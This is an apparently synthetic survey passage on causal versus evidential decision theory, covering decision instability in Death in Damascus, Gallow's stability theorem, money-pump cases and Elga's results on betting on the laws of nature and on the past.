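The more Paul leans towards pressing the button, the worse pressing looks to him. In Death in Damascus, the same thing happens with every option. Gibbard and Harper introduced the case in 1978, adapting a much older tale. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death will go to the city named in his appointment book, which he filled in weeks ago using highly reliable predictions of where the man would be. The man dies if he is in that city and otherwise survives.

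If surviving is worth 100 and dying 0, CDT values the options as follows:

U(stay) = 100 × P(the book names Aleppo)

U(flee) = 100 × P(the book names Damascus)

Suppose the book is never wrong and the man is 90% sure that he will flee. He is then 90% sure that the book names Aleppo, so staying is worth 90 and fleeing is worth 10. CDT recommends staying. But if he follows this advice and becomes 90% sure that he will stay, the two values swap and CDT recommends fleeing. EDT's advice doesn't change, because each option is worth 0 given that he chooses it.

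CDT's advice can also change in the opposite direction, so that a forbidden option becomes rational once someone chooses it. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow imagines someone who is choosing which of two embryos to fertilise and believes that only the welfare of actual people counts. Either embryo would become a person with a life worth living. If she expects to choose the right-hand embryo, CDT forbids choosing the left-hand one. But if she chooses the left-hand one, its welfare is what counts, so her choice was rational. Gallow thinks a permission that lapses as soon as someone uses it is not a genuine permission, and that a prohibition is just as odd if it lapses as soon as someone violates it.

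### Ratifiable choices and equilibrium

An option is ratifiable if CDT would still rank it first given the beliefs the agent would have if it knew it would choose that option. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, neither staying nor fleeing is. Tossing a fair coin to decide is ratifiable if Death can't predict the toss. But Armendt (2019) points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that the case can be changed so that Death would notice the coin and come to wherever the man is.

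Some causal decision theorists look for an equilibrium instead. The agent's act probabilities, meaning its probabilities for what it will choose, are in equilibrium if they meet two requirements:

- all the options that the agent might choose have the same expected value;
- no option that it is sure not to choose has a higher one.

Gallow gives the example of a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to start the fire, and the traveller can stop only one of them. History books record that the library burned, so whichever general the traveller stops, the other one must have had the orders. Let p be the probability that the traveller will stop the left general, and let saving the library be worth 1. The right general has the orders with probability p, so

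U(stop left) = 1 − p

U(stop right) = p

These are equal only at p = ½. Being certain of stopping either general is not an equilibrium, because stopping the other would then look better.

The equilibrium shifts if the options differ in cost. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a version in which the man values his life at $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. If he stays with probability p, the options are equally good when 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000p − 1, which gives p = 0.5005. An agent who acts on the equilibrium will therefore sometimes pay $1 to flee to Aleppo and die there anyway. EDT and FDT both recommend staying and keeping the dollar.

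CDT's verdict is harder to accept in a case from Ahmed. The man can buy a coin for $1 and flip it to choose his city. Death can foresee the purchase but not how the coin will land, so buying it gives the man a 50% chance of survival. Otherwise he is sure to die. According to CDT, the coin is worth ½ × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Fleeing is now free, so the values of staying and fleeing add up to $1,000, and one of them is always worth at least $500. CDT therefore never recommends the coin.

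Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends indifference to using the coin when it is free. Solomon argues that for a man bound for Aleppo, the objective chance of dying is already 1 or 0, depending on which city is written in the book, and the coin is as likely to raise that chance to a half as to lower it. But this argument treats a chance of 0 as a real possibility, even though the man knows that if he goes to Aleppo without the coin, he will find Death there.

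### Three conditions on stable theories

Gallow calls a theory stable if two tables are enough to determine its ranking of the options, and that ranking is complete and has no cycles. One table, V, gives the value of each option in each state, and the other, P, gives the probability of each state conditional on each option. EDT is stable, and so is a theory that permits any option with positive probability in some equilibrium. CDT is not stable, because its ranking also depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option.

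Gallow proves that no stable theory can meet all three of the following conditions. In them, A ⪰ B means that A is at least as rational as B, A ≈ B means that they are equally rational, and A ≻ B means that A is more rational than B.

Suppose a choice between A and B cannot influence whether an event E happens. The Sure Thing Principle says that if A ≈ B supposing E does not happen, then A ⪰ B overall if and only if A ⪰ B supposing E happens. For example, someone offered a bet on whether the world will end tonight can ignore the possibility that it will, because nobody would pay anyone if it did.

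The ban on uniform domination says that an option is irrational if it is uniformly worse than every other option. Option a is uniformly worse than option b if there is a number x such that

u(a, s) < x < u(b, s) in every state s

The ban on uniformly worse options is weaker than a ban on dominated ones. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates taking one, but taking one is not uniformly worse, because it can pay $1,000,000 and taking both can pay as little as $1,000. Evidentialists can therefore take one box and still accept the ban.

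Risk neutrality says that, for an agent that is neither averse to risk nor fond of it, a theory should treat an expected amount like a known one. Gallow illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent can take or refuse $1,000, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time has already paid $1,000,000 into the agent's bank account if she predicted a refusal:

| | She predicted taking | She predicted refusing |
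|---|---|---|
| Take | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Someone who takes the $1,000 expects 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000 = $201,000. Working out the other entries in the same way gives the table that one gets by multiplying V by P:

| | Value to the self that takes | Value to the self that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Take | $201,000 | $801,000 |
| Refuse | $200,000 | $800,000 |

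In a second problem, an infallible predictor sets out exactly these sums, depending on which choice she foresees. Risk neutrality requires a stable theory to rank the options the same way in both problems, so it must treat (V, P) like (V·P, I). Here I is the identity matrix, which gives the conditional probabilities for an infallible predictor. The entries of V·P are the ratings U_b(a) that Briggs's future selves give to the options. A stable theory that meets this condition can therefore use only those ratings.

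### The proof

The proof first shows that any single self's ratings can be rescaled without changing the ranking. Suppose we add to any problem a state in which every option pays the same amount, β. This state has probability 1 − α if the agent chooses one particular option, and probability zero if it chooses any other. The options are equally good in the new state, so by the Sure Thing Principle the ranking must be the same as in the original problem. But if the self that chose that particular option rated something at x before, it now rates it at αx + (1 − α)β. The ranking depends only on the ratings, so this change of scale cannot affect it. By repeating or reversing the step, we can multiply all of one self's ratings by any positive number and add any constant.

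The rest of the proof needs only one decision problem. Gallow states it abstractly, but it also works as a variant of Death in Damascus. Suppose there is a 10% chance, whatever the man does, that Death has lost his book and will wait in Damascus. Otherwise the book is infallible. Surviving is worth 1 and dying is worth 0.

1. Suppose Death has lost the book. Fleeing is then certain to save the man and staying is certain to kill him, so by the ban on uniform domination, flee ≻ stay.
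2. Suppose instead that Death has the book. Each self then rates its own option 0 and the other option 1. Nothing in the ratings distinguishes fleeing from staying, so flee ≈ stay.
3. By the Sure Thing Principle, flee ≻ stay in the problem as a whole.
4. The ratings in the problem as a whole are:

| | Value to the self that flees | Value to the self that stays |
|---|---|---|
| Flee | 0.1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0 |

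5. Rescale the ratings of the self that flees by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8. They become 0 and 1. Rescaling cannot change the ranking, so it is still true that flee ≻ stay.
6. But these are now exactly the ratings from step 2, where flee ≈ stay. This is a contradiction.

Any probability below one half would work in place of 10%. The theory based on equilibria breaks the Sure Thing Principle at step 3. Its equilibrium gives fleeing a probability of 5/9 and staying 4/9, so the theory permits both, although fleeing is better if Death has lost the book and no worse if he hasn't. EDT fails at step 5. It values fleeing at 0.1 and staying at 0, but after the rescaling it values both at 0.

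### A weaker principle fails too

Gallow shows that no stable theory can combine risk neutrality with both a weak Sure Thing Principle and a stronger ban. The weak principle applies when A and B have exactly the same outcome whenever E does not happen. Under the stronger ban, whatever was rational must remain rational after the deletion of an option that is uniformly worse than every other.

In the proof, each of three options A, B and C pays 1 in its own state and 0 in the other two. The probabilities of the states depend on the choice:

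| | If the agent chooses A | If it chooses B | If it chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's state | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| B's state | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| C's state | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |

The three options are symmetrical, so they tie. A and B both yield 0 in C's state, so by the weak principle they must still tie once that state is ruled out. The self that chose A then rates A at 2/5 and B at 3/5, the self that chose B rates them at 1/3 and 2/3, and every self rates C at 0. Risk neutrality lets us treat these ratings as known payoffs. C is then uniformly worse than the others, so deleting it should leave both A and B rational. But with C gone, A is always worth less than ½ and B always more, so A is irrational.

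Gallow's Three Doors case shows that CDT violates the stronger ban. Door X costs the agent $100 and door P pays $100. Door Q pays $101 if an infallible predictor foresaw that the agent would choose X, and nothing otherwise. CDT recommends Q to an agent that is more than about 99% sure it will choose X, but it would recommend P if X were not available. It is much more natural to reason that nobody should choose X, that Q is worthless to anyone who doesn't, and that the agent should therefore choose P.

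### Which condition to give up

Armendt would give up stability. He argues that CDT recommends whatever is best given the agent's current beliefs, and that a new recommendation after new evidence is an update, much as a good adviser says something different when news comes in. If the agent stops deliberating because it is tired or out of time, the rational act is the one that looks best at that moment. If the agent can see that more thought would only lead to a tie, Armendt says it should "just pick".

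This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that CDT contradicts itself, but it only works for CDT with nothing added. Joyce wants deliberation to run its course, as in Paul's case, and Arntzenius requires the agent to be in equilibrium when it decides. Gallow notes that Joyce's theory still depends on the agent's initial act probabilities, so it is not stable, yet it also violates the Sure Thing Principle. Deliberation also doesn't reliably make CDT and EDT agree. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines Simon Huttegger's proposal for reconciling them through deliberation, and argues that it needs questionable further assumptions in Death in Damascus.

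Adopting evidential decision theory (EDT) is one way to give up the Sure Thing Principle. EDT is stable and satisfies risk neutrality and both bans, but it violates even the weak principle. In the three-option problem, it assigns A and B the same value, 2/6. Once C's state is ruled out, it ranks B above A, by 2/3 to 2/5, although A and B have the same payoff in that state. The ranking changes because C's state is more likely given B than given A. Causal decision theorists consider that difference irrelevant, since the choice does not cause the state.

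Gallow and others who want a theory that is both causal and stable must give up the principle too. This is awkward for them, because a state in which two acts would bring about the same thing seems irrelevant to a comparison of what the acts would bring about. They accept this because they find unstable advice worse.

### Extracting money from causal decision theorists

Unstable advice is a more serious problem if following it loses money. Causal decision theorists can defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem as making the best of a poor opportunity. To rule out that defence, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, devised a case in which the agent can walk away for free but CDT recommends a losing deal.

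A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all this. Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so buying yields an average of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and EDT recommends buying nothing.

CDT uses the buyer's probabilities before choosing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. Then

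P(money in box 1) + P(money in box 2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

At least one box must therefore contain money with probability ½ or more. Buying that box has an expected value of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends a purchase. Once the purchase is made, a buyer who follows CDT agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. Requiring the choice to be ratifiable doesn't help, because none of the three options is. Even buying nothing isn't ratifiable, since a buyer who is sure of doing so will expect money in both boxes and prefer to buy one.

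A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer expects to follow CDT on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so on Monday CDT recommends paying the $0.20. The buyer could have kept the money by refusing both offers.

The argument assumes that the buyer cannot commit on Monday to buying nothing, and cannot make a random choice that the seller can't predict. A buyer who could toss an unpredictable coin to choose between the boxes would gain $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller could empty the boxes if she sees a coin, and that a seller who has a deterministic program's source code can predict its choice. The argument also works if the seller predicts less well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead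 of $3. Buying one of them then has an expected value of at least $0.05 under CDT, while the buyer loses about $0.055 on average.

A version of CDT that follows whatever plan looked best on Monday avoids the certain loss, but it still buys a box when there is only one decision to make. Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest a more thorough repair, in which the buyer considers several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each option by its expected value under whichever is worst for it. This buyer would decline both boxes but still take both in Newcomb's problem. Their argument therefore counts heavily against CDT in its usual form, but it doesn't require one-boxing.

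The option to delay a choice can also cause trouble for CDT. *Frustration and Delay* describes an agent who can either take one of two boxes now or accept $1,000 and choose between them in five minutes. A brain scan has already detected which box the agent will choose. CDT recommends turning down the $1,000, so the agent foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer and gains nothing in return.

### A cycle that also exploits stable theories

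A stable theory does not guarantee protection from exploitation. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, describes three boxes whose contents depend on a prediction that is right 80% of the time, with errors split evenly between the other two boxes. A negative amount is a bill that the agent must pay:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
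| Box C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Suppose the agent has to choose between A and B alone. If it has chosen A, it values A at $0 and B at $70. If it has chosen B, it values A at −$70 and B at $0. Either way, it prefers B by $70. By the same reasoning, it prefers C to B and A to C. An assistant asks the agent to name a box, then offers to switch it for the next one in the cycle for $60. According to CDT, paying always gains the agent $10, so it pays even if it knew from the start that the offer was coming. But any box it ends up with is worth $0 on average, so it loses $60 each time, and it could have named the final box at the start for free.

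This argument assumes only that when one of two options looks better whichever the agent chooses, the agent should take it. Wedgwood's benchmark theory and Gallow's own theory satisfy this assumption, so agents who follow them lose the $60 too. An agent who follows EDT values every box at $0 and never pays.

The verdicts in this case also seem to violate the familiar principle that adding an irrelevant option should not make a bad choice acceptable. Choosing box A is irrational when B is the only alternative, but acceptable when C is also available. Gallow answers that C is relevant because it adds a reason to prefer A to B, namely that A is better than C and C is better than B. This plausibly keeps the principle, but Gallow admits that it doesn't save the $60.

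Gallow responds to the loss of money by comparing an agent that cannot bind its later self to several people who share a resource and do badly together, though each chooses rationally. Gallow adds that evidentialists also lose money in some sequences of choices. In one example, an evidentialist chooses between two boxes on behalf of Oliver, an orphan who can see inside both. Box M always contains $10 more than box L, but a 90% reliable predictor has put much more in both if she predicted L. EDT values L at $90 and M at $20. If Oliver says what he sees, the evidentialist will take M, so EDT recommends giving up $60 of Oliver's money to keep him quiet.

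The comparison shows that evidentialists have losses to explain too, but the causal decision theorist's loss remains. The appeal to separate selves is less convincing for an agent that can make plans and keep them.

### A safe third option

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, offer a case against CDT that needs only one decision. An envelope contains $40, and two boxes contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has divided the $100 to spoil the agent's choice:

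| | Predicted box A | Predicted box B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The two boxes add up to $100 in every column, so CDT always values at least one of them at $50 or more and never recommends the envelope. But people who take a box usually get nothing. Spencer and Wells think it is rational to take the envelope here and to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They conclude that choosing a dominated option can be rational, and they defend taking both boxes on grounds other than dominance.

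*Cheating Death in Damascus* has an example of such an option. The man can also climb Mount Olympus, and if he dies there he will speak with the gods. After the cost of the climb, dying on Olympus is worth $500 to him and surviving there is worth −$1. Staying or fleeing is worth $1,000 if he survives and $0 if he dies. Wherever Death is waiting, Olympus is worse than either city. But Death always predicts correctly, so people who climb end up with $500 and the others with nothing. EDT and FDT recommend climbing, but no standard version of CDT can.

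Solomon replies that the wish to take the envelope is ordinary caution, which CDT can allow for. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p². Suppose it thinks the Frustrater predicted the envelope with probability ½ and each box with probability ¼. Each box is then worth

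$50 × (¾)² + $50 × (¼)² = $31.25

which is less than $40. Without the squares each box would be worth $50. Causal decision theorists who think such caution rational can therefore recommend the envelope, and those who think it irrational can dismiss the intuition as a familiar mistake.

The reply supports a weaker verdict than Spencer and Wells wanted. If the agent thinks the two boxes are equally likely to have been predicted, the envelope is best only while the agent's probability that the envelope was predicted is below about 77%. Above that, even this cautious agent prefers the boxes. Solomon accepts that CDT can permit taking the envelope but cannot always require it. He also grants that caution does not help in Death in Damascus, where both options carry the same risk. Gallow's theorem is unaffected, since it concerns the advice a theory gives to risk-neutral agents.

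Caution does help with an extension of the case, also by Spencer, in which the agent first chooses between a room with $35 and a room where it will face the Frustrater. An ordinary CDT agent expects that in the second room it would take a box and probably get nothing, so it takes the $35, although it could enter the second room and take the envelope containing $40. A cautious agent that expects to take the envelope will choose the second room. Solomon acknowledges that causal decision theorists who reject this kind of caution cannot give this answer.

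Borchert and Spencer show in *Newcomb, Frustrated* that averaging CDT and EDT does not always give the verdict wanted by someone who favors taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope here. They double the money in the boxes to $200 and let the agent either take the envelope for free or pay $20 for it. A second predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if she predicted that the agent would pay. Someone who likes both original verdicts should presumably take the envelope without paying.

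Suppose a theory gives weight w to EDT's values and 1 − w to CDT's, and that the predictors are perfect. Paying is $20 better than taking the free envelope according to EDT and $20 worse according to CDT, so it beats the free envelope whenever w is above one half. Either box is $40 worse than the free envelope according to EDT, but one of them is at least $60 better according to CDT, so at least one box beats the free envelope whenever w is one half or less. No weighting therefore makes the free envelope the best option.

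More elaborate theories do not give this verdict either. Spencer's own theory recommends paying the $20. Gallow's theory recommends a box, even without the second predictor. It favours the envelope when the boxes contain $100 between them but not when they contain $200, although in both cases someone who takes a box will probably find it empty.

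## Betting on the laws of nature and Newcomb's problem about the past

Causal decision theorists can answer Gallow's theorem by accepting unstable advice. This doesn't answer the theorem in Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021), which applies to EDT and the main forms of CDT, including those that give stable advice. Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, adapted the theorem's two cases from Ahmed. Both concern an agent who believes a deterministic theory of physics. The laws of such a theory, together with the complete state of the world at any one moment, entail everything that happens at every other moment.

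### The two cases

Let D be the claim that the laws of nature are those of some particular deterministic theory, such as Newtonian mechanics. The agent thinks that D is more likely true than false. In Betting on the laws, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. All she cares about is endorsing a truth or denying a falsehood:

| Betting on the laws | D is true | D is false |
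|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | 1 | 0 |
| Keep hand down | 0 | 1 |

It seems obvious, even to someone with no view about decision theory, that she should raise her hand, because the stakes are equal, D is probably true, and she cannot influence the laws. A causal decision theorist has a further reason to agree, because CDT is supposed to hold fixed whatever the choice cannot influence.

In Newcomb on the past, the agent has the same options and the same beliefs but wants different things. Let H be the claim that a full description of the world as 1900 began, combined with D, would logically imply that she now raises her hand. H is only about the state of the world in 1900, so it can be true even if D is false. She very much wants H to be true, which is worth M to her, and she slightly prefers to keep her hand down, which is worth T:

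| Newcomb on the past | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
| Keep hand down | M + T | T |

If M is 1,000,000 and T is 1,000, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the state of the world in 1900 in place of the prediction. Raising her hand would be excellent evidence for H, but she cannot affect what happened then. Keeping her hand down is better by T whether or not H is true, so anyone who takes both boxes because of dominance should agree that she ought to keep it down.

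### Suppositional theories

A possible world is a complete way that things could be. Elga calls a decision theory suppositional if it values an option A by starting with the agent's probabilities P, supposing that she chooses A, and using the resulting probabilities P_A to average the values of the possible worlds:

U(A) = Σ P_A(w) · v(w), summed over the possible worlds w

Elga requires only that P_A obey the laws of probability and give A itself a probability of 1. Theories differ in how they get from P to P_A:

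| Theory | Probability of X, supposing A |
|---|---|
| EDT | P(X given A) |
| CDT based on counterfactuals | P(X would be true if she chose A) |
| Lewis's CDT | Σ P(k) · P(X given A and k), summed over the causal hypotheses k |

Ahmed showed that several versions of CDT fail in one case or the other. Elga's later proof also covers suppositional theories that nobody has thought of yet. It would still apply if a causal decision theorist invented a new account of counterfactuals or a new set of causal hypotheses, because the resulting theory would still be suppositional.

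### The proof

Each claim can be true or false, which gives four combinations. The letters a to f stand for the unknown probabilities that a theory assigns to them, supposing each option:

| | H true, D true | H true, D false | H false, D true | H false, D false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The two zeros follow from the definition of H. If D is true and she raises her hand, then the state of the world in 1900 and the laws entailed that she would, so H is true. So there is no possible world in which she raises her hand while D is true and H is false. If D and H are both true, she raises her hand, so there is no possible world in which she keeps it down while both are true. The probabilities in each row add up to 1.

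1. In Betting on the laws, raising her hand is worth a, and keeping it down is worth d + f. Raising it is better only if d + f < a.
2. In Newcomb on the past, raising her hand is worth M(a + b). Keeping it down is worth Md + T, since she gets T for certain. Keeping it down is better only if a + b − d < T/M. This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b − d cannot be positive. Therefore a + b ≤ d.
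3. Adding f to both sides gives a + b + f ≤ d + f, and d + f is less than a by step 1. So a + b + f < a, which means that b + f < 0. But b and f are probabilities, and two non-negative numbers cannot add up to less than zero.

Some numbers show how the attempt to satisfy both verdicts breaks down. Suppose the agent is 90% confident in D and thinks she is equally likely to raise her hand or not. If D is false, she thinks H is equally likely to be true or false, whatever she does. A theory could hold the laws fixed, so that D keeps its probability of 0.9 under either supposition. It could instead hold the past fixed, so that H keeps its probability of 0.5:

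| | Laws bet: raise | Laws bet: keep down | Past: raise | Past: keep down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the laws fixed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 950,000 | 51,000 |
| Holding the past fixed | 0.45 | 0.55 | 500,000 | 501,000 |

If the laws stay fixed, supposing that she raises her hand lifts the probability of H to 0.95, and she raises her hand in both cases. If the past stays fixed, the same supposition makes D improbable. Worlds where D and the state of 1900 entail that her hand stays down have a probability of 0.45, and all of that probability must move to worlds where D is false. She then keeps her hand down in both cases, and so denies a theory she thinks is 90% likely.

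Elga also proves that no suppositional theory can hold both fixed. Holding both fixed would require a + b = d and a = e. Substituting these into d + e + f = 1 gives 2a + b + f = 1, so a is at most ½. But a would then be the agent's probability for D, which is more than ½.

A compromise between the two can give both desired verdicts, but only for some sizes of M. Let a be 0.5005, d be 0.5, and b and f be 0. Endorsing D is then worth 0.5005 and denying it 0.5, while in Newcomb on the past, raising her hand is worth 500,500 and keeping it down 501,000. But if M is ten times larger, raising her hand becomes the better option, worth 5,005,000 against 5,001,000 for keeping it down. The dominance argument for keeping it down doesn't depend on the size of M, so a causal decision theorist cannot accept this reversal.

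Elga's result is the clearest example of placing more demands on a theory than it can meet at once. A lookup table could list both verdicts. They conflict only because a suppositional theory must derive both from the same P_A. Someone who wants to resist Gallow's theorem can doubt the Sure Thing Principle, which evidentialists already reject. Elga's result relies instead on the suppositional form, which is harder to doubt because evidentialists and most causal decision theorists use it.

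### Denying the theory one believes

The usual version of CDT does not deliver the desired verdict about the laws. It relies on Lewis's account, which says that if someone had acted differently, the past would have been the same until just before the act, when a small violation of the actual laws would have led to the different act. Suppose that D is true and the agent endorses it. If she had denied it instead, some law of D would have failed, so D would have been false and her denial true. Similar reasoning shows that whenever an endorsement of D would be true, a denial would be true too. CDT therefore ranks denial at least as high as endorsement, however strong the evidence for D.

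One could defend this by claiming that choices influence the laws. Elga reports that Bales is sympathetic to this idea on the view that laws of nature are just patterns in what happens. But the agent would be in an awkward position. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, imagines a colleague asking her why she denied a theory that all their evidence supports. She would have to reply that she believes the theory, but that it would have been false if she had endorsed it, so the colleague, who did endorse it, should be grateful to her.

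### Letting the past depend on the choice

Evidentialists reject dominance reasoning, so they raise their hands in Newcomb on the past and the theorem poses no difficulty for them. A causal decision theorist can reach the same verdict by adopting philosopher Cian Dorr's account of counterfactuals. Dorr holds that if the agent had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the whole past slightly different, perhaps only in microscopic detail. Elga suggests that the result may be tolerable because hardly anyone has such eccentric wishes about 1900.

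In *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (2021), Schwarz objects that Dorr's account conflicts with the point of CDT. Giving up T would not cause anything good, he thinks, since nothing the agent did would have caused the state of the world in 1900. The original difficulty also returns with the past in place of the laws. Suppose that the agent has strong evidence about the state of the early universe, and that this state and the laws entail that she will confirm it when asked. If the laws would have stayed the same had she denied it, then the early state would have been different and her denial would have been true. Dorr's account can therefore lead her to deny what she believes about the past.

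Whether people want the agent to raise her hand in Newcomb's problem about the past depends on how one tells the story. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* describes a bet that pays $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept it, and costs $1 if they don't. To someone certain of determinism, accepting looks like taking free money. Ahmed's original case, in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, has a similar appeal. Bet 1 pays $10 if yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause you to take Bet 2, and otherwise costs $1. Bet 2 pays $1 on the same condition, and otherwise costs $10. Bet 1 is better in either case, but people who take it lose $1 and people who take Bet 2 win $1.

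Schwarz replies that in such stories the agent can arguably control whether she wins. By taking Bet 1, she makes it false that the past caused her to take Bet 2. If the bookmaker settles the bet by watching what she does, the payoff depends on her act, not on the past. When the claim is strictly about the state of the world long ago, as H is, Schwarz leans towards the dominant option. The intuition against that option may well come from versions of the case in which it isn't dominant. Schwarz therefore considers only the bet on the laws a serious problem for CDT.

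### Leaving out what cannot happen

Two proposals are meant to keep most of CDT while rejecting dominance in cases like Newcomb's problem about the past. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) describe Simone, who is certain of determinism. She is offered a bet that will win her a car worth $10,000 if a claim about the past is true and lose her $10 if it is false. She is 99% confident that the claim is true, but she also knows that if it is true, it determines that she refuses the bet. Under ordinary CDT, the bet is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90 to her. But she could take the bet and win only if the laws of nature were violated.

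Their selective causal decision theory deletes that combination before calculating. The only remaining outcome if Simone accepts the bet is that she loses $10, so she should refuse. In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, they say, the agent doesn't know of any combination that would break the laws, so the theory deletes nothing and she takes both boxes. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the theory can recommend taking both boxes in every version of the problem.

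Sandgren and Williamson also leave open how sure the agent must be that a combination would break the laws, and consider requiring certainty, high confidence or knowledge. If they require certainty, someone 99% sure of the relevant laws should go back to choosing the dominant option. Deleting combinations also does not by itself solve the bet on the laws, and they later proposed a separate repair for it.

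Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* offers a single rule for both cases. The agent should value each option on the assumption that the facts beyond her influence leave her able to choose it. This rule matches EDT if she is certain that those facts determine her act, matches CDT if she is certain that they don't, and gives a weighted mixture of the two if she is unsure. For the agent who is 90% confident in D, if either act is possible when D is false, endorsing D is worth 0.82 and denying it 0.18. In Newcomb on the past, raising her hand is worth about 909,000 and keeping it down about 92,000. She therefore raises her hand in both cases.

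Kment's rule has a drawback for causal decision theorists, because it implies that someone certain that the past and the laws settle her choice should take one box even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The recommendation also changes abruptly. Suppose that the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. If she believes that earlier facts made one of her options 99.99% likely, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. These values stay the same as that probability rises, until she becomes certain that earlier facts settle her choice. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

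Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising, because the probability of the million, given that an option is possible, jumps too. This explains the jump, but it is still strange that so much money should depend on an experimentally undetectable difference between near-certainty and certainty.

The rule does not always recommend endorsing the theory one believes, either. In one of Kment's examples, the agent gives the following probabilities to three possibilities about a deterministic theory L:

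| Possibility | Probability | Acts that are possible |
|---|---|---|
| L is true, and the past entails that she denies it | 60% | Deny |
| L is true, and the past entails that she endorses it | 10% | Endorse |
| L is false | 30% | Either |

She is 70% confident in L. But among the possibilities in which she can endorse L, it is true in only 10 parts out of 40, so endorsing is worth ¼. Among those in which she can deny L, it is false in 30 parts out of 90, so denying is worth ⅓. Kment accepts that she should deny L and finds this plausible on reflection. Kment's theory therefore supports neither of Elga's verdicts as a general rule, although it does support the one about the laws in simpler versions of the case.

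### Whether the agent faces a decision

Some causal decision theorists deny that cases like these are decisions at all. Howard Sobel argued that an agent who thinks something already determines her act cannot consistently regard both options as open. Sandgren and Williamson object that people who believe in determinism would then never face a decision. On Joyce's narrower version, there is no real decision if the payoffs depend on claims that determine what the agent does, but a determinist can still decide whether to carry an umbrella.

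According to Kment, Joyce's reasoning implies that the agent should consider only the possibility that determinism is false. In Kment's example, someone who is almost certain that determinism is true must choose between two bets. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. The second costs $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 otherwise. If she considers only the possibility that determinism is false, she will choose the second bet, which will almost certainly cost her $1,000,000.

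Schwarz (2021) prefers to say that the supposition of an option is undefined in these cases, so there is no fact about what the agent should do. This avoids bad advice but gives no advice to a physicist who wants to know whether to endorse the theory her evidence supports.

### Giving up the suppositional form

The proof depends on its two zeros, which arise because a suppositional theory considers only possible worlds in which the agent takes the option. A theory can avoid them by following the statistician Leonard Savage (1954) and treating an option as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state, even a state that entails that the agent does something else. Schwarz explored this approach in 2014. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, develop a version that adds impossible worlds, in which the actual laws and past hold but the agent does what they rule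 out.

The agent in the numerical example could then keep all her probabilities for H and D, whichever option she supposes she takes. Endorsing D would be worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1. In Newcomb's problem about the past, raising her hand would be worth 500,000 and keeping it down 501,000. These values give both desired verdicts.

The drawback is that, when she supposes that she raises her hand, 45% of her probability goes to worlds where the laws and the past entail that it stays down. Schwarz asks what else is true in such a world. If the laws and the past hold there and her hand is raised, then the hand is both up and down, and it is unclear how much anyone should value a contradictory outcome. The question doesn't arise in Elga's tables because he stipulates that the agent cares about very few things. Williamson and Sandgren want to keep the impossibilities in impossible worlds to a minimum,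 but a general theory would still need a way to value such worlds.

Benchmark theory also doesn't have the suppositional form, because it averages how much better an option does than the alternatives instead of the values of the option's outcomes. Elga notes that it gives both verdicts. But it sometimes recommends pressing the Psychopath Button just because Paul has a third, even worse option.

McNamara keeps ordinary possible worlds and lets the way we suppose something vary with the context. People already do this in conversation. One person may say that a man standing on a roof would have died if he had jumped, and another that he would have lived, since he would have jumped only if there had been a net. Similarly, the agent could hold the laws fixed when she bets on them and the past fixed when she cares about the past. Elga had suggested exploring this approach, but warned that it isn't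 obvious what to do when one decision combines both concerns.

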